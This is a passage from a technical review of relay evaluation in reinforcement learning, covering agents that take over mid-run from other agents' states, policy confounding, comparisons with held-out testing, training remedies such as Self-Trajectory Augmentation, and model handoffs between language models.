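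TD3 agents also train on data from their earlier policies, but on Humanoid they still failed from most states reached by other agents. This result is harder to reconcile with Suau and colleagues' theory, but it is still consistent with it, because under the theory a replay buffer helps only if its contents are varied enough.

Lan and colleagues trained SAC agents with an unlimited replay buffer, which could hold all three million training steps instead of the latest million. If the standard agents failed because they had lost their early experience, the larger buffer should have helped. The table gives the failure rates.

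| Stranger agents | Humanoid, standard buffer | Humanoid, unlimited | Walker2d, standard buffer | Walker2d, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0% | 34.1% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| TD3 | 33.6% | 24.0% | 22.7% | 38.2% |
| PPO | 48.8% | 43.4% | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO | 83.8% | 80.1% | 19.9% | 28.5% |

Failures fell slightly on Humanoid and rose on Walker2d. Lan and colleagues also report that the agents with unlimited buffers received less reward in ordinary evaluation.

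Neither change is certain. If each published spread describes ten separately trained agents, the differences for SAC strangers have a standard error of about 11 percentage points on both robots, which is larger than the improvement on Humanoid and not much smaller than the rise on Walker2d. The improvement on Humanoid may not be real, because standard SAC agents in the 200-step version of the test failed about as often as the agents with unlimited buffers did here. Still, the larger buffer clearly did not solve the problem on these robots, although it did in the grid worlds.

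Part of the reason may be what the early experience contains. Key2Door has only 14 combinations of location and key, and an agent moving at random will eventually visit nearly all of them. A humanoid robot moving at random soon falls over, so keeping its early data gives it many examples of falling but few of running in another agent's posture.

The advantage result is also hard to apply to the robots. Lan and colleagues based their PPO agents on the implementation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which came from OpenAI's Baselines code. That code normalises advantages, so the robot agents probably did too, but Lan and colleagues don't report it. They must have changed some settings or the length of training, since their PPO agents earned about 5,170 on Humanoid and Engstrom and colleagues' earned 806. Nobody has reported a relay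 between PPO agents trained without advantage normalisation, although it would be a simple way to test Suau's idea on robots.

The SAC agents' value estimates are evidence against a pure shortcut. An agent that no longer tracks whether it has the key should value location 6 equally highly with or without it, but the SAC agents valued states reached by other agents lower than their own. The overestimates in Amidar are closer to what a shortcut would produce. The SAC evidence is not conclusive, because the network that estimates values is separate from the policy and may use information that the policy does not.

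The simplest version of the lack-of-experience explanation, that agents fail in states they haven't visited, also conflicts with some of the evidence. Lan and colleagues mapped the states collected during training by six agents and by a seventh trained with their remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation. Many areas of the map contained other agents' states but none from the seventh. Agents trained with the remedy nevertheless failed far less often after takeovers. An agent evidently doesn't need to have visited another agent's states to handle them, though a wider range of practice may still explain the improvement.

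### What remains conjecture

Suau and colleagues cite the robots' fixed postures as "a simple form of policy confounding". They suggest that an agent following one policy can memorise the best action for each state, and may rely on irrelevant features when it does so. This is plausible for a robot with a steady gait, because the position of one joint largely predicts the positions of the others. If an agent always holds its torso at the same angle, it can mostly ignore that angle. When it takes over from an agent that leans further forward, it may act as though the torso were still at its usual angle.

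But no one has shown that the robots' networks ignore anything of this kind. Suau and colleagues say their paper does not address to what extent the phenomenon occurs in more realistic settings, and Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments from the advantage experiments. The formal theory also concerns variables that a representation either keeps or drops, whereas a robot's policy may keep the torso's angle but give it too little weight.

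Researchers could use the signal-switching test from Frozen T-Maze on a robot. They would take a takeover state, change only the torso angle in the policy's input, and see whether its action changes. The altered reading wouldn't have to be physically possible, since the body need not move. If the action hardly changed, while agents that survive the takeover responded strongly to the same edit, that would be good evidence of a shortcut. Running the relay at several points in training would also help, since Lan and colleagues tested only fully trained agents. A failure rate that fell and then rose again would resemble PPO's results in the grid worlds.

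As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested policy confounding in a larger environment. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) report the closest result on advantages in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. When they stopped normalising advantages, the model did about as well on the training problems and better on held-out problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition. Like Suau, they argue that updates should fade as a policy approaches its best performance and that normalisation prevents this. They did not test the model on unfamiliar paths through the same problems, so the result supports the account of normalisation but not the theory of policy confounding.

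Shortcuts can also come from how people collect the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) discusses robots that follow written instructions. If the training data always pairs a task with the same scene or camera position, the robot can recognise the task from the picture and ignore the instruction. More data helps only if it adds the missing variation, which may also be why three million steps of a robot's own history helped SAC so little.

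*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools such as web search. Some feature of a question can make a model more likely to search even when the task doesn't call for it. The model can ignore the search result and still answer correctly, so the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary searches. As in Key2Door, ordinary scores don't reveal the mistake, but here the misleading feature is already in the question before the model acts.

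## What this test shows that held-out testing does not

Researchers usually use held-out testing to check whether an agent has learned more than its own routine. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, runs trained agents once on each of 1,000 sampled grid layouts and, in a separate test, runs a two-legged walker on 128 new terrains from each of six classes. An agent that solves 1,000 new layouts has clearly not memorised a single route, but it may still be unable to continue from a position that another agent reached.

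### Why new levels can miss old weaknesses

The argument goes as follows:

1. Held-out testing changes where a run begins, or the world in which it takes place.
2. The agent under test then chooses every action.
3. If the agent tends to avoid a controllable state, its held-out runs will therefore rarely reach that state, and the test will say little about what happens there.

The first two steps describe how researchers have tested agents for years. Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, became a common benchmark after 2020. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) uses Procgen's usual split of 200 levels for training, 50 for tuning and 100 for testing. A level fixes the initial state and the transition function, and the agent plays from there. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*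 (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) also defines a test case as the initial configuration of the environment. It changes nothing after the agent's first action, to keep the scenario authentic.

Held-out testing can miss failures in states that the agent rarely reaches. Suppose one in 10,000 held-out runs passes through a certain kind of state, and the agent fails from it 80% of the time. About 92% of tests with 1,000 runs would show no such failures. If the researcher starts the agent in that state, two runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. The state is rare only because this agent avoids it, and another agent may pass through it on every run.

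### When varied starts are enough

Relay evaluation changes only the distribution of starting states, so a held-out test with sufficiently varied levels or random starts could in principle cover the same ground. If its starts included every controllable state, they would include every state in which the agent takes over from another. How much relay evaluation adds in practice depends on how close real held-out tests come to that coverage.

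Some held-out tests come very close to relay evaluation. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses Four Rooms, a grid in which an agent must find its way through doorways to a goal. Each level specifies the doorways, the goal, and the agent's starting square and direction. The agent has no speed or posture, so its state halfway through a run is just another square and direction, and a different level could start there. Relay evaluation would add almost nothing to a held-out test with enough of these starts.

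A level can also force an agent into states it would not usually reach. The diversion sign and the ice in Suau and colleagues' grid worlds pushed agents off their usual paths, and rough ground can make any walker stumble. This works if the obstacle leads to the states the researcher cares about. A walker that trips on a rock starts its stumble from its own gait, so it may never come near the posture of another walker on flat ground.

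The objection is weakest where an agent needs a series of well-chosen actions to reach a state, which can happen even in a very simple task. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that search for crashes automatically. One of its tasks was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The car's state is only two numbers, position and velocity, so random starts could easily cover every combination. But Kang and colleagues followed earlier studies in varying the starting position and keeping the starting velocity fixed, to avoid invalid tests. Other combinations came up only if the agent's own swings produced them.

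Covering the combinations is much harder for a walking robot. Walker2d's observation has 17 numbers. If a researcher draws each one at random from its full range, the chance that all 17 land within a window one tenth as wide, around a particular takeover state, is 10⁻¹⁷. The chance of hitting any useful window is higher, because other agents' gaits pass through many of them. But most random draws would probably leave the robot in a position it can't recover from, whereas a stranger agent reaches useful states by walking.

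Testing from varied starts can still be useful in itself. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy from one fixed start, then varies the start to expose weaknesses in unusual situations. How much such a test reveals depends on which starts the researcher thinks to include.

### Reachable and unreachable states

Weltevrede and colleagues define two terms that help describe the difference in their recent work on zero-shot generalisation, which means performing well in new situations without further training. A state is reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it in the training levels, and unreachable otherwise. A test level is reachable if its first state is. In Four Rooms, this means that the level's goal and doorways match those of a training level, so only the agent's starting position is new. Weltevrede and colleagues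 trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones.

*Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, distinguishes reachable generalisation, meaning success from reachable starts, from unreachable generalisation, meaning success from unreachable ones. Relay evaluation measures reachable generalisation, because a stranger agent got to every takeover state from the normal start, in the environment where the test agent trained. In the terms used for Amidar, takeover states are off-policy for the test agent. Most held-out levels measure unreachable generalisation.

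Weltevrede and colleagues also show that a collection of levels can be treated as one large environment if the agent can observe everything that affects rewards and transitions. The level then determines only where a run begins. In Four Rooms, each combination of goal and doorways becomes a separate region, and no action leads from one region to another. Held-out testing puts the agent in a region it has never entered, while relay evaluation puts it in a region where it has trained for millions of steps, but in a part it has rarely or never visited.

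Weltevrede and colleagues set reachable generalisation aside because training on more reachable states "trivially improves" it. That claim about training is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that ordinary agents already generalise well to reachable states. Weltevrede and colleagues also point out that an agent that stops exploring trains only on the states along its best routes. The Humanoid agents in the relay could have visited one another's postures but didn't, and they often fell when started from them.

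Narrow routes can also cause failures on new levels. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is in the centre. In each of four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and sees a different background colour. Each colour therefore corresponds to one best first move, and an agent can learn to choose its move by colour alone. PPO agents learned all four levels perfectly but failed when the background was a new colour. This closely resembles policy confounding. As in Key2Door, a relay between good agents would not expose the reliance on colour, because they all go straight to the centre.

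Training on a wider range of reachable states made the PPO agents much better at handling the new colour. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in Four Rooms from training new policies to imitate an agent on diverse states from its training levels. So the two kinds of generalisation can improve together, although doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the other.

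### Other tests and what they detect

Held-out levels are one of four common ways to look for weaknesses that ordinary evaluation misses. The table compares them with relay evaluation.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out levels or start seeds | The layout or the starting state | Reliance on particular levels | Failures in states the agent avoids |
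| Altered physics | The transition function, for example through wind or a heavier body | Reliance on one way of moving | Failures from other agents' states under normal physics |
| Perturbed observations | The readings the agent receives | Sensitivity to sensor errors | Failures in unfamiliar states with correct readings |
| Automated search | Whatever the search program controls, usually the initial configuration | Rare failures among the cases it can generate | Failures from states it cannot generate |
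| Relay evaluation | The agent that controls the first part of the run | Failures from states that other good agents reach | Failures with new layouts, physics, sensors or goals |

How much a held-out test reveals depends on how different the held-out material is from the training material. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on one text-based task at a time. After training on ALFWorld, a simulated household, its success rate on that task rose from 25.8% to 73.0%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop that this stage of training left out, its success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. A test on new household tasks alone would have missed this loss. But the model took every step itself in both environments, so its scores don't measure whether it could finish a task that another model had begun.

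*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) set an early pattern for testing agents under altered physics. It used three versions of each of six control tasks: one with fixed physical parameters, one with parameters drawn from a moderate range, and one with more extreme values. Agents did better when the test parameters resembled those in training, and ordinary algorithms mostly generalised better than two methods meant to improve generalisation.

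A more recent example uses the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, size, drive train and other features were. They trained agents on the more typical 80% and held out the rest. On the long Nürburgring track, an agent that received only the current observation completed a lap with 95.9% of the training cars and 81.9% of the held-out cars. Their method, SPARC, also uses recent observations and actions to infer how the car handles, and its agent completed a lap with 89.0% of the held-out cars. On a short rallycross track, both agents completed a lap with every held-out car, so the effect of unfamiliar cars on completion depended heavily on the course.

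A car with unfamiliar handling may also drift onto parts of the track that the agent normally avoids, so altered physics can reveal some of the same weaknesses as a relay. But if the car crashes, it's hard to tell whether the handling or the position caused the crash, whereas relay evaluation keeps the handling the same.

In the simplest test with perturbed observations, the agent receives s + δ instead of the true state s, where δ is a small error. It chooses its action from π(a | s + δ), but the environment responds according to s. ATLA, one of the robust training methods in the relay experiments, alternates between training the agent and training an adversary to pick the most harmful errors.

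*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such robust methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance to actions, physics and timing as well as observations. On average, the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both became much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was meant to handle did not reliably predict where it did well. This makes it less surprising that robots trained to withstand sensor errors still fell so often after takeovers.

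An automated search program uses earlier results to look for cases where the agent fails, instead of sampling tests at random. Kang and colleagues ran five search methods and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks. In one task, BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The agent under test failed in 1.6% of 1,000 random configurations. The best search method, MDPFuzz, found 11,945 distinct crashes in about 359,000 tests (3.3%), while random testing found 8,026 (1.8%). In the driving simulator CARLA, the rates were 15.2% for MDPFuzz and 6.6% for random testing, though MDPFuzz's results there varied a lot between repetitions.

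Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if an independently trained policy succeeded from the same configuration, which is the same safeguard as using a third agent to check a takeover state. But finding more crashes didn't mean finding more kinds of crash. When they grouped the crashes in CARLA by how the car behaved, the crashes MDPFuzz found fell into two groups on average, while those found by random testing fell into about six. Different search methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so a search that stops finding new failures may have run out of only the kind it is good at finding.

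Search can also be efficient. Lin and colleagues direct their search towards obviously hard configurations, such as a lander that starts at high speed, and spread the remaining tests widely. Their method used less than half the resources of random testing. Like most of the searches Kang and colleagues compared, it alters only the start of a run.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* comes much closer to a relay. Each test repeats the opening moves of a successful run of Super Mario Bros. found by a search program, which is in effect the stranger agent, and then hands control to the agent being tested for 40 steps. The agent with the most available moves failed in about 38% of these tests, and the agent with the fewest failed in 10%. But the tests deliberately hand over control close to danger, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail from an ordinary moment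 in another agent's good run.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to combine search with relay evaluation. Its method runs several policies from each candidate state and scores the state's difficulty as the share that fail, provided at least one succeeds. With five policies, a state from which four fail scores 0.8, but one from which all five fail scores 0 because it may be impossible. A researcher could use this score to select the most revealing takeover states. The failure rate from those states would overestimate the rate for the whole relay, since the selection drops the easy ones.

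### Agents that pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a researcher trains four walkers on the same generated terrains and tests each one in two ways. In the held-out test, the walker runs from the start of new terrains. In the relay, it takes over from stranger agents on the training terrains. Each cell in this invented example gives the share of runs that end in a fall, first for the held-out test and then for the relay.

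| | Few falls in the relay | Many falls in the relay |
|---|---|---|
| **Few falls on new terrains** | Walker A: 3%, 4% | Walker B: 3%, 60% |
| **Many falls on new terrains** | Walker C: 45%, 5% | Walker D: 50%, 65% |

Walker A copes with new ground and with other walkers' postures. This is the best result of the four, but it doesn't show that A could take over from another walker on new ground, where it would face both difficulties at once.

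Walker B can cross unfamiliar terrain as long as it has been in control from the first step. A researcher who ran only the held-out test would rate B as highly as A. B may be adequate for a task that it always starts and finishes itself.

Walker C has the opposite problem. It can recover from a wide range of postures on the terrains it was trained on, but it fails on new ones. Training on more varied terrain would probably help C more than extra practice at takeovers on the same terrains.

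Walker D fails both tests, which could mean that it has two separate weaknesses or that it is a poor walker in general. Its failure rate on the training terrains, from its own starts, would help show which. If D already falls half the time there, we learn nothing specific about generalisation from either test.

Real agents resemble at least two of these walkers. For the robots in Lan and colleagues' experiments, a held-out start seed only changes the tiny random shift in the starting position, so ordinary evaluation was already a held-out seed test. The Humanoid agents passed it easily but failed many takeovers, so they resemble B. This is direct evidence that tests with new seeds can miss relay failures. The evidence for new levels is less direct because Lan and colleagues kept each environment fixed. It rests mainly on the argument that an agent's own actions keep it away from certain states.

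The standard Amidar agent was closer to C, since edits to the board hurt its performance more than swaps with other agents did, though the swaps may have been too easy.

### What relay evaluation cannot show

Relay evaluation in a fixed environment does not show how an agent would handle new layouts, physics, sensors or goals, because it changes none of them. An agent that never failed a takeover could still trip on an unfamiliar step, lose its balance in a side wind, misread a faulty sensor or fail if the task changed from walking forwards to walking backwards.

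Grooten and colleagues trained agents on Walker2d, one of the robots in the relay experiments, within one range of wind speeds and tested them across a range twice as wide. A low failure rate in the relay would not predict a good result in the wind tests, because none of the takeovers involved wind. A good result in the wind tests would not guarantee success in the relay either, because the agent would have controlled the robot from the start of every run.

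Researchers could combine the tests by running a relay on held-out levels. They would need stranger agents that can already handle those levels, and they would have to separate the effect of the new level from the effect of the takeover, for example by measuring four failure rates. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time from the start of training levels, 15% from the start of new levels and 30% after takeovers on training levels. If the two effects added up, it would fail after about 40% of takeovers on new levels. A rate of 70% would mean that each difficulty makes the other worse, which neither test could show alone.

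## Training agents to take over from unfamiliar states

An agent can get better at takeovers by practising them. Lan and colleagues tried two kinds of practice, one using states from other agents and one using only the agent's own past. Both reduced failures on all three robots tested, but the results also show that this kind of training can easily spoil the test meant to measure its effect.

### Starting from other agents' states

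Lan and colleagues trained up to sixteen extra SAC agents on each robot and saved states from the best 75% of their runs. They then trained a new SAC agent that began about 90% of its episodes from a random saved state. These episodes lasted at most 100 steps, while the rest began normally and could last 1,000. If no episode ended early, about 47% of the agent's training steps would come from episodes that began from a saved state.

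The new agent chose all its own actions after each restart. Adding the other agents' recorded actions to its replay buffer would have been simpler, but Lan and colleagues expected most training methods to handle actions so unlike the agent's own poorly. Later work on language models supports this choice. In *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a model continued partial answers written by a slightly earlier version of itself. It scored 52.2 on a programming benchmark when trained only on its own continuations, 50.2 when also trained on the earlier version's words, and 48.6 with ordinary training.

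The table shows how failure rates changed with the number of pretrained agents.

| Robot and stranger agents | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0% | 55.7% | 41.5% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO | 83.8% | 90.8% | 78.8% | 71.9% | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| Walker2d, SAC | 26.9% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Hopper, SAC | 32.6% | 19.8% | 10.2% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

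When training used only one pretrained agent, failures on Humanoid rose by 17.7 percentage points. Lan and colleagues suggest that the new agent overfitted to the pretrained agent's runs, which is plausible, since nearly half its practice could have gone into recovering from one particular posture. But the rise may be partly chance. Its standard error is about 12 points if the published spreads describe ten separately trained agents. The safer conclusion is that training with one pretrained agent did not help on Humanoid.

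The improvement on Humanoid stopped after eight agents. The difference between 11.4% and 13.2% is small compared with the spread of about seven points in each result. Lan and colleagues think the robot can run in too many styles for a few more agents to cover them. Training time may also have mattered, because the new agent always had three million steps, so adding partners left less practice with each one. Another possible reason is that the partners were all SAC agents, and failures on SA-PPO states never fell much below 60%. A mixture of training methods might have done better than more SAC agents, but nobody appears to have tried it.

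The method also takes a lot of computation, because using sixteen partners means training seventeen agents. On Humanoid, the resulting agents fell in 2.7% of ordinary runs, compared with 0.6% for standard SAC agents, although both had about the same average return.

### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Self-Trajectory Augmentation, or STA, needs no other agents. An agent's behaviour changes during training, so its own history contains states that it no longer visits. Keeping that history in an unlimited replay buffer had not solved the problem. STA instead puts the current agent back into its old states and lets it act from there:

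1. Run the agent from the normal start about 10% of the time and from a saved state otherwise. A run from a saved state lasts at most 100 steps.
2. Add the run to the replay buffer and score each state by the sum of the next 50 rewards.
3. Save every state whose score is in the top 75% of the latest batch.
4. Before the next restart, draw five candidates at random from the saved states that still score well by the agent's current standards.
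5. Calculate the Q-value of the agent's preferred action in each candidate, and restart from the candidate with the lowest one.

The fourth step is needed because a score that was good early in training may be poor later. STA records the highest value the 75% cut-off has reached and divides it by a number γ, which is at least 1. Suppose the highest cut-off so far is 280 points. With γ = 1.0, a candidate must score at least 280. With γ = 1.6, it needs only 175, so more states from early in training, when the agent was less skilled, qualify.

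A high score means that the agent once did well from the state, and a low Q-value means that the current agent estimates a low return from it. A state with both is one that the agent used to handle and may have forgotten how to. If STA used the Q-value alone, it would probably select many states in which the robot was already falling.

Lan and colleagues tested STA on the same stranger agents as before.

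| Robot and stranger agents | Standard SAC | Sixteen pretrained agents | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 48.8% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker2d, SAC | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper, SAC | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Hopper, TD3 | 31.9% | 3.1% | 13.8% |

The sixteen-agent rates for Walker2d and Hopper are slightly lower here than in the previous table. The rates in that table are the same as those Lan and colleagues give for restarts of 50 steps, so the two tables probably use different restart lengths.

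STA used the same three million steps as standard SAC, and its agents earned at least as much reward in ordinary evaluation. They still ran in a single posture, and after a takeover they moved the robot into that posture and kept running.

On Hopper, STA did worse than practice with sixteen agents. Lan and colleagues point out that a one-legged robot can hop in a limited number of ways, so sixteen agents probably cover most of them. STA also helps less on this robot because Hopper agents give familiar and unfamiliar states nearly the same Q-values.

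Using more candidates greatly reduced failures on Humanoid. With one candidate, which amounts to a random choice, agents failed from 19.7% of SAC states, compared with 8.5% with two and 5.8% with five. On SA-PPO states, the rates were 64.2%, 48.5% and 25.2%. Random restarts helped, but choosing states with low Q-values accounted for much of the improvement, especially on the hardest states. On Hopper, with γ at 1.0, using five candidates instead of two only reduced failures on SAC states from 19.8% to 14.1%.

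### What the improvement shows about the test

STA agents used the same training method and amount of experience as the standard SAC agents, and they never practised from a stranger agent's states. Their success is therefore good evidence that many of the standard agents' failures were avoidable.

The calculation used earlier for Walker2d also gives a minimum share of avoidable failures for Humanoid. In states from SA-PPO agents, at least about 70% of the standard SAC agents' failures happened in states that some STA agent survived. For states from SAC agents, the minimum is about 85%. Both figures assume that the standard SAC and STA agents faced the same states, or equally difficult samples.

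### Keeping the scoring agents separate

Suppose a researcher trains a walker from the saved states of eight stranger agents. If the walker then fails from only 5% of those agents' states, it can continue from positions it has practised. Its failure rate from the states of eight new agents, which might be 30%, measures how well it generalises.

The researcher has to hold back whole agents for testing, and preferably all the agents from at least one training method. If the researcher holds back only some of each agent's states, a test state from one run may be almost identical to a training state from another, because a steady gait repeats the same cycle of positions.

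Tuning can also bias the result, even if the agent never trains from the scoring agents' states. If a researcher tests several settings on those states and reports the lowest failure rate, that rate will tend to be too low, because the chosen setting may have done well partly by chance. A relay evaluation therefore needs up to three separate groups of stranger agents, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final score.

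Lan and colleagues describe their pretrained agents as additional, so the practice and scoring groups were apparently separate. But they compared settings on the same stranger agents they used for the main results, and report no separate group for tuning. The next table shows STA's failure rates on Hopper for each value of γ they tried. They used 1.6 in their main results.

| Setting | SAC states | TD3 states | PPO states | ATLA-PPO states |
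|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 32.6% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| STA, γ = 1.0 | 14.1% | 17.6% | 12.8% | 21.2% |
| STA, γ = 1.1 | 23.6% | 18.3% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| STA, γ = 1.3 | 23.2% | 28.5% | 21.2% | 28.9% |
| STA, γ = 1.6 | 9.8% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 10.2% |

The rates don't change steadily with γ, which suggests that chance played a large part. With γ at 1.3, most of the benefit disappears. The published Hopper results are therefore probably too good, and finding out by how much would require new stranger agents.

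The Humanoid result is much less doubtful, because even the worst of the four settings gave failure rates of 9.1% on SAC states and 48.5% on SA-PPO states, far below those of standard agents. The choice of γ could have made the exact figures of 5.8% and 25.2% too low, but it can't explain the whole improvement. The 100-step restart length and the observation that agents give low Q-values to states they fail from also came from comparisons on the same strangers.

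An improvement from tuning can disappear on new games, as a recent study of a card game shows. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) excluded all their test games from training and reported no results on the games they had used to choose an agent. After further training, one agent won 148 of 1,024 test games, compared with 118 for the previous version, but on 2,048 new games the two versions won 252 and 251. Chance could produce such a difference even more easily in a relay evaluation with ten stranger agents per method.

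### Which stored states are worth practising

Chen and Xie also tested whether restarts help. Agents trained with restarts began about half of their training episodes from their own earlier states, and every test game began from the normal start. One version spread the restarts evenly over twelve kinds of situation, such as boss fights. Another restarted more often from the situations where the agent was losing most of its full games. For one character, agents trained with the second version won 10.6% of test games, while those trained with evenly spread restarts or no restarts won 7.0%. For a second character, agents trained with each of the three methods won between 5.2% and 5.6%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three training runs per method and character, but evenly spread restarts brought no average gain for either character.

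An agent can sometimes gain more by practising a stage where it loses fewer games. Chen and Xie give the example of a two-stage game in which an agent passes the first stage in 60% of attempts and the second in 50%, so it wins 30% of games. It loses 40% of all games in the first stage and 30% in the second. Increasing the first stage's pass rate by ten percentage points would raise the win rate to 35%, while the same improvement in the second would raise it to 36%.

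In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) started a learning agent from states in an expert's runs, which is close to practising with pretrained agents. Their maze has a narrow bridge between pits of lava. They favoured starting states from which the agent's episodes soon ended, since these were likely to be near danger. Agents trained this way learned far faster than agents whose starting states were drawn evenly from the expert's runs. They also scored their agents from a separate set of starting positions, to avoid testing them only on what they had practised. They used only one maze.

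Restarts can also help an agent learn a task that it would otherwise never complete. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a simulated humanoid learned to open doors by restarting from recent snapshots of each stage. With 100 snapshots, it reached every stage within about 1,700 rounds of training. With ten, it took more than 4,000, and with none it failed to learn to grasp the handle. *VIRAL* (2025) found that restarts from human demonstrations were critical for a humanoid that walks and handles objects. These results concern learning the task and don't show how well either robot would take over from another agent.

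Success during restart training can also be misleading because the agent may have little of the task left to finish and may practise from only a few states. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Pac-Man, partly from positions saved shortly before it had died. In one training batch, the model cleared the maze in all 192 attempts. But 132 of these were restarts in the hardest stage, and 96 of those began with at most 15 of the original 118 pellets left. All 132 came from eleven saved positions. In a separate training run, the model's success rate from the normal start of new mazes peaked at 81%. Researchers should therefore report how much of the task remains after each restart and how many different states the agent practises from.

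### Training without resets

STA needs a simulator that can return to any saved state. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) object to treating such methods as models of how an agent could learn in the real world, where nobody can reset the environment at will. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that trains in a simulator and only later runs elsewhere. In a small demonstration on MountainCar, Vandergrift and colleagues used random resets for the first two million steps of PPO training and then switched them off. The agent still did better than one trained without resets.

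Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, needs no resets. Each training episode starts with a random number of exploratory steps, much like the random opening actions that helped in Amidar. The agent then tries to complete the task from wherever it ends up and learns only from this second part. In Four Rooms, agents that explored throughout training visited more situations but estimated the value of those situations less accurately and did worse on new levels. Explore-Go would be harder to use on Humanoid, because an exploring robot would probably fall long before it reached another agent's running posture.

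Another approach is to teach an agent to return to familiar states. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. For each recorded step from a state s to a state s′, the method adds a little random noise to s and trains a model to predict an action that leads from the altered state to s′. The agent then learns to imitate that model. The paper's proof that this brings the agent back towards its data covers only states close to the recorded ones. Another agent's posture may be much further away, so the method might help after a push but not after a takeover.

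*Prepare Before You Act* (2025) applies a similar idea to the scene around a robot. The robot first puts the scene into one of a smaller set of familiar arrangements, then begins its task. With the same amount of training data, this lowers a theoretical upper limit on how much worse the robot does in new situations than in training. The method helps only if the robot can rearrange the scene safely, and for a humanoid in mid-stride, getting back to a familiar posture is the difficult part.

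## Language models that continue another model's work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the text before it. That text can come from any source, so a program can stop one model halfway through a maths problem and pass its unfinished reasoning to a second model to finish. If the models are agents that run commands and edit files, the second model also has to continue from the files as the first one left them.

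Companies already switch models in the middle of real work. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar et al., 2026) gives upgrades and switches between providers as common reasons. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson et al., 2026) notes that coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code have a command for changing models, so a user can switch to a stronger model when a cheap one gets stuck.

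### What the second model inherits

A language model's takeover state consists of the text so far and whatever earlier commands have changed, such as files or database entries. The text includes the task, earlier messages, commands and their output.

The text is the second model's only memory of the earlier work, and its description of the files can be incomplete or wrong. A robot's saved state doesn't have this problem because it contains no account of the earlier run.

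The basic procedure of relay evaluation also applies to language models, but the way it chooses takeover states applies less well. Lan and colleagues took these states from runs that went well, while most studies of language models use whatever state the first model was in, even if that model was weaker or had already made a mistake. The second model may then fail because the state is bad rather than unfamiliar.

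The states the first model leaves are usually still controllable in a loose sense, since the second model can ignore misleading text and undo a bad edit if it has enough steps left. Most language-model studies compare the second model's result with its own result when it does the whole task alone, rather than with a reference failure rate.

Researchers can't save effort by scoring a new model against a recording of the original model's run. In *The Replay Gap*, a model that took over early in a software task chose a different first action from the original model in about three quarters of cases. Some of this was chance, because original models restarted from the same point also changed their first action, in 6% of cases for one model and 35% for the other. After an early switch, a recording would place the new model in the wrong state for 92% to 97% of its later decisions.

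### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models could get back on track after misleading text appeared in their reasoning. They used 15 openly available models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The test went as follows:

1. Choose a problem that the model can solve, and record its reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning off at the start, or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
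3. Add the words "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of the model's reasoning on a different problem.
4. Let the model continue, and check its final answer to the original problem.

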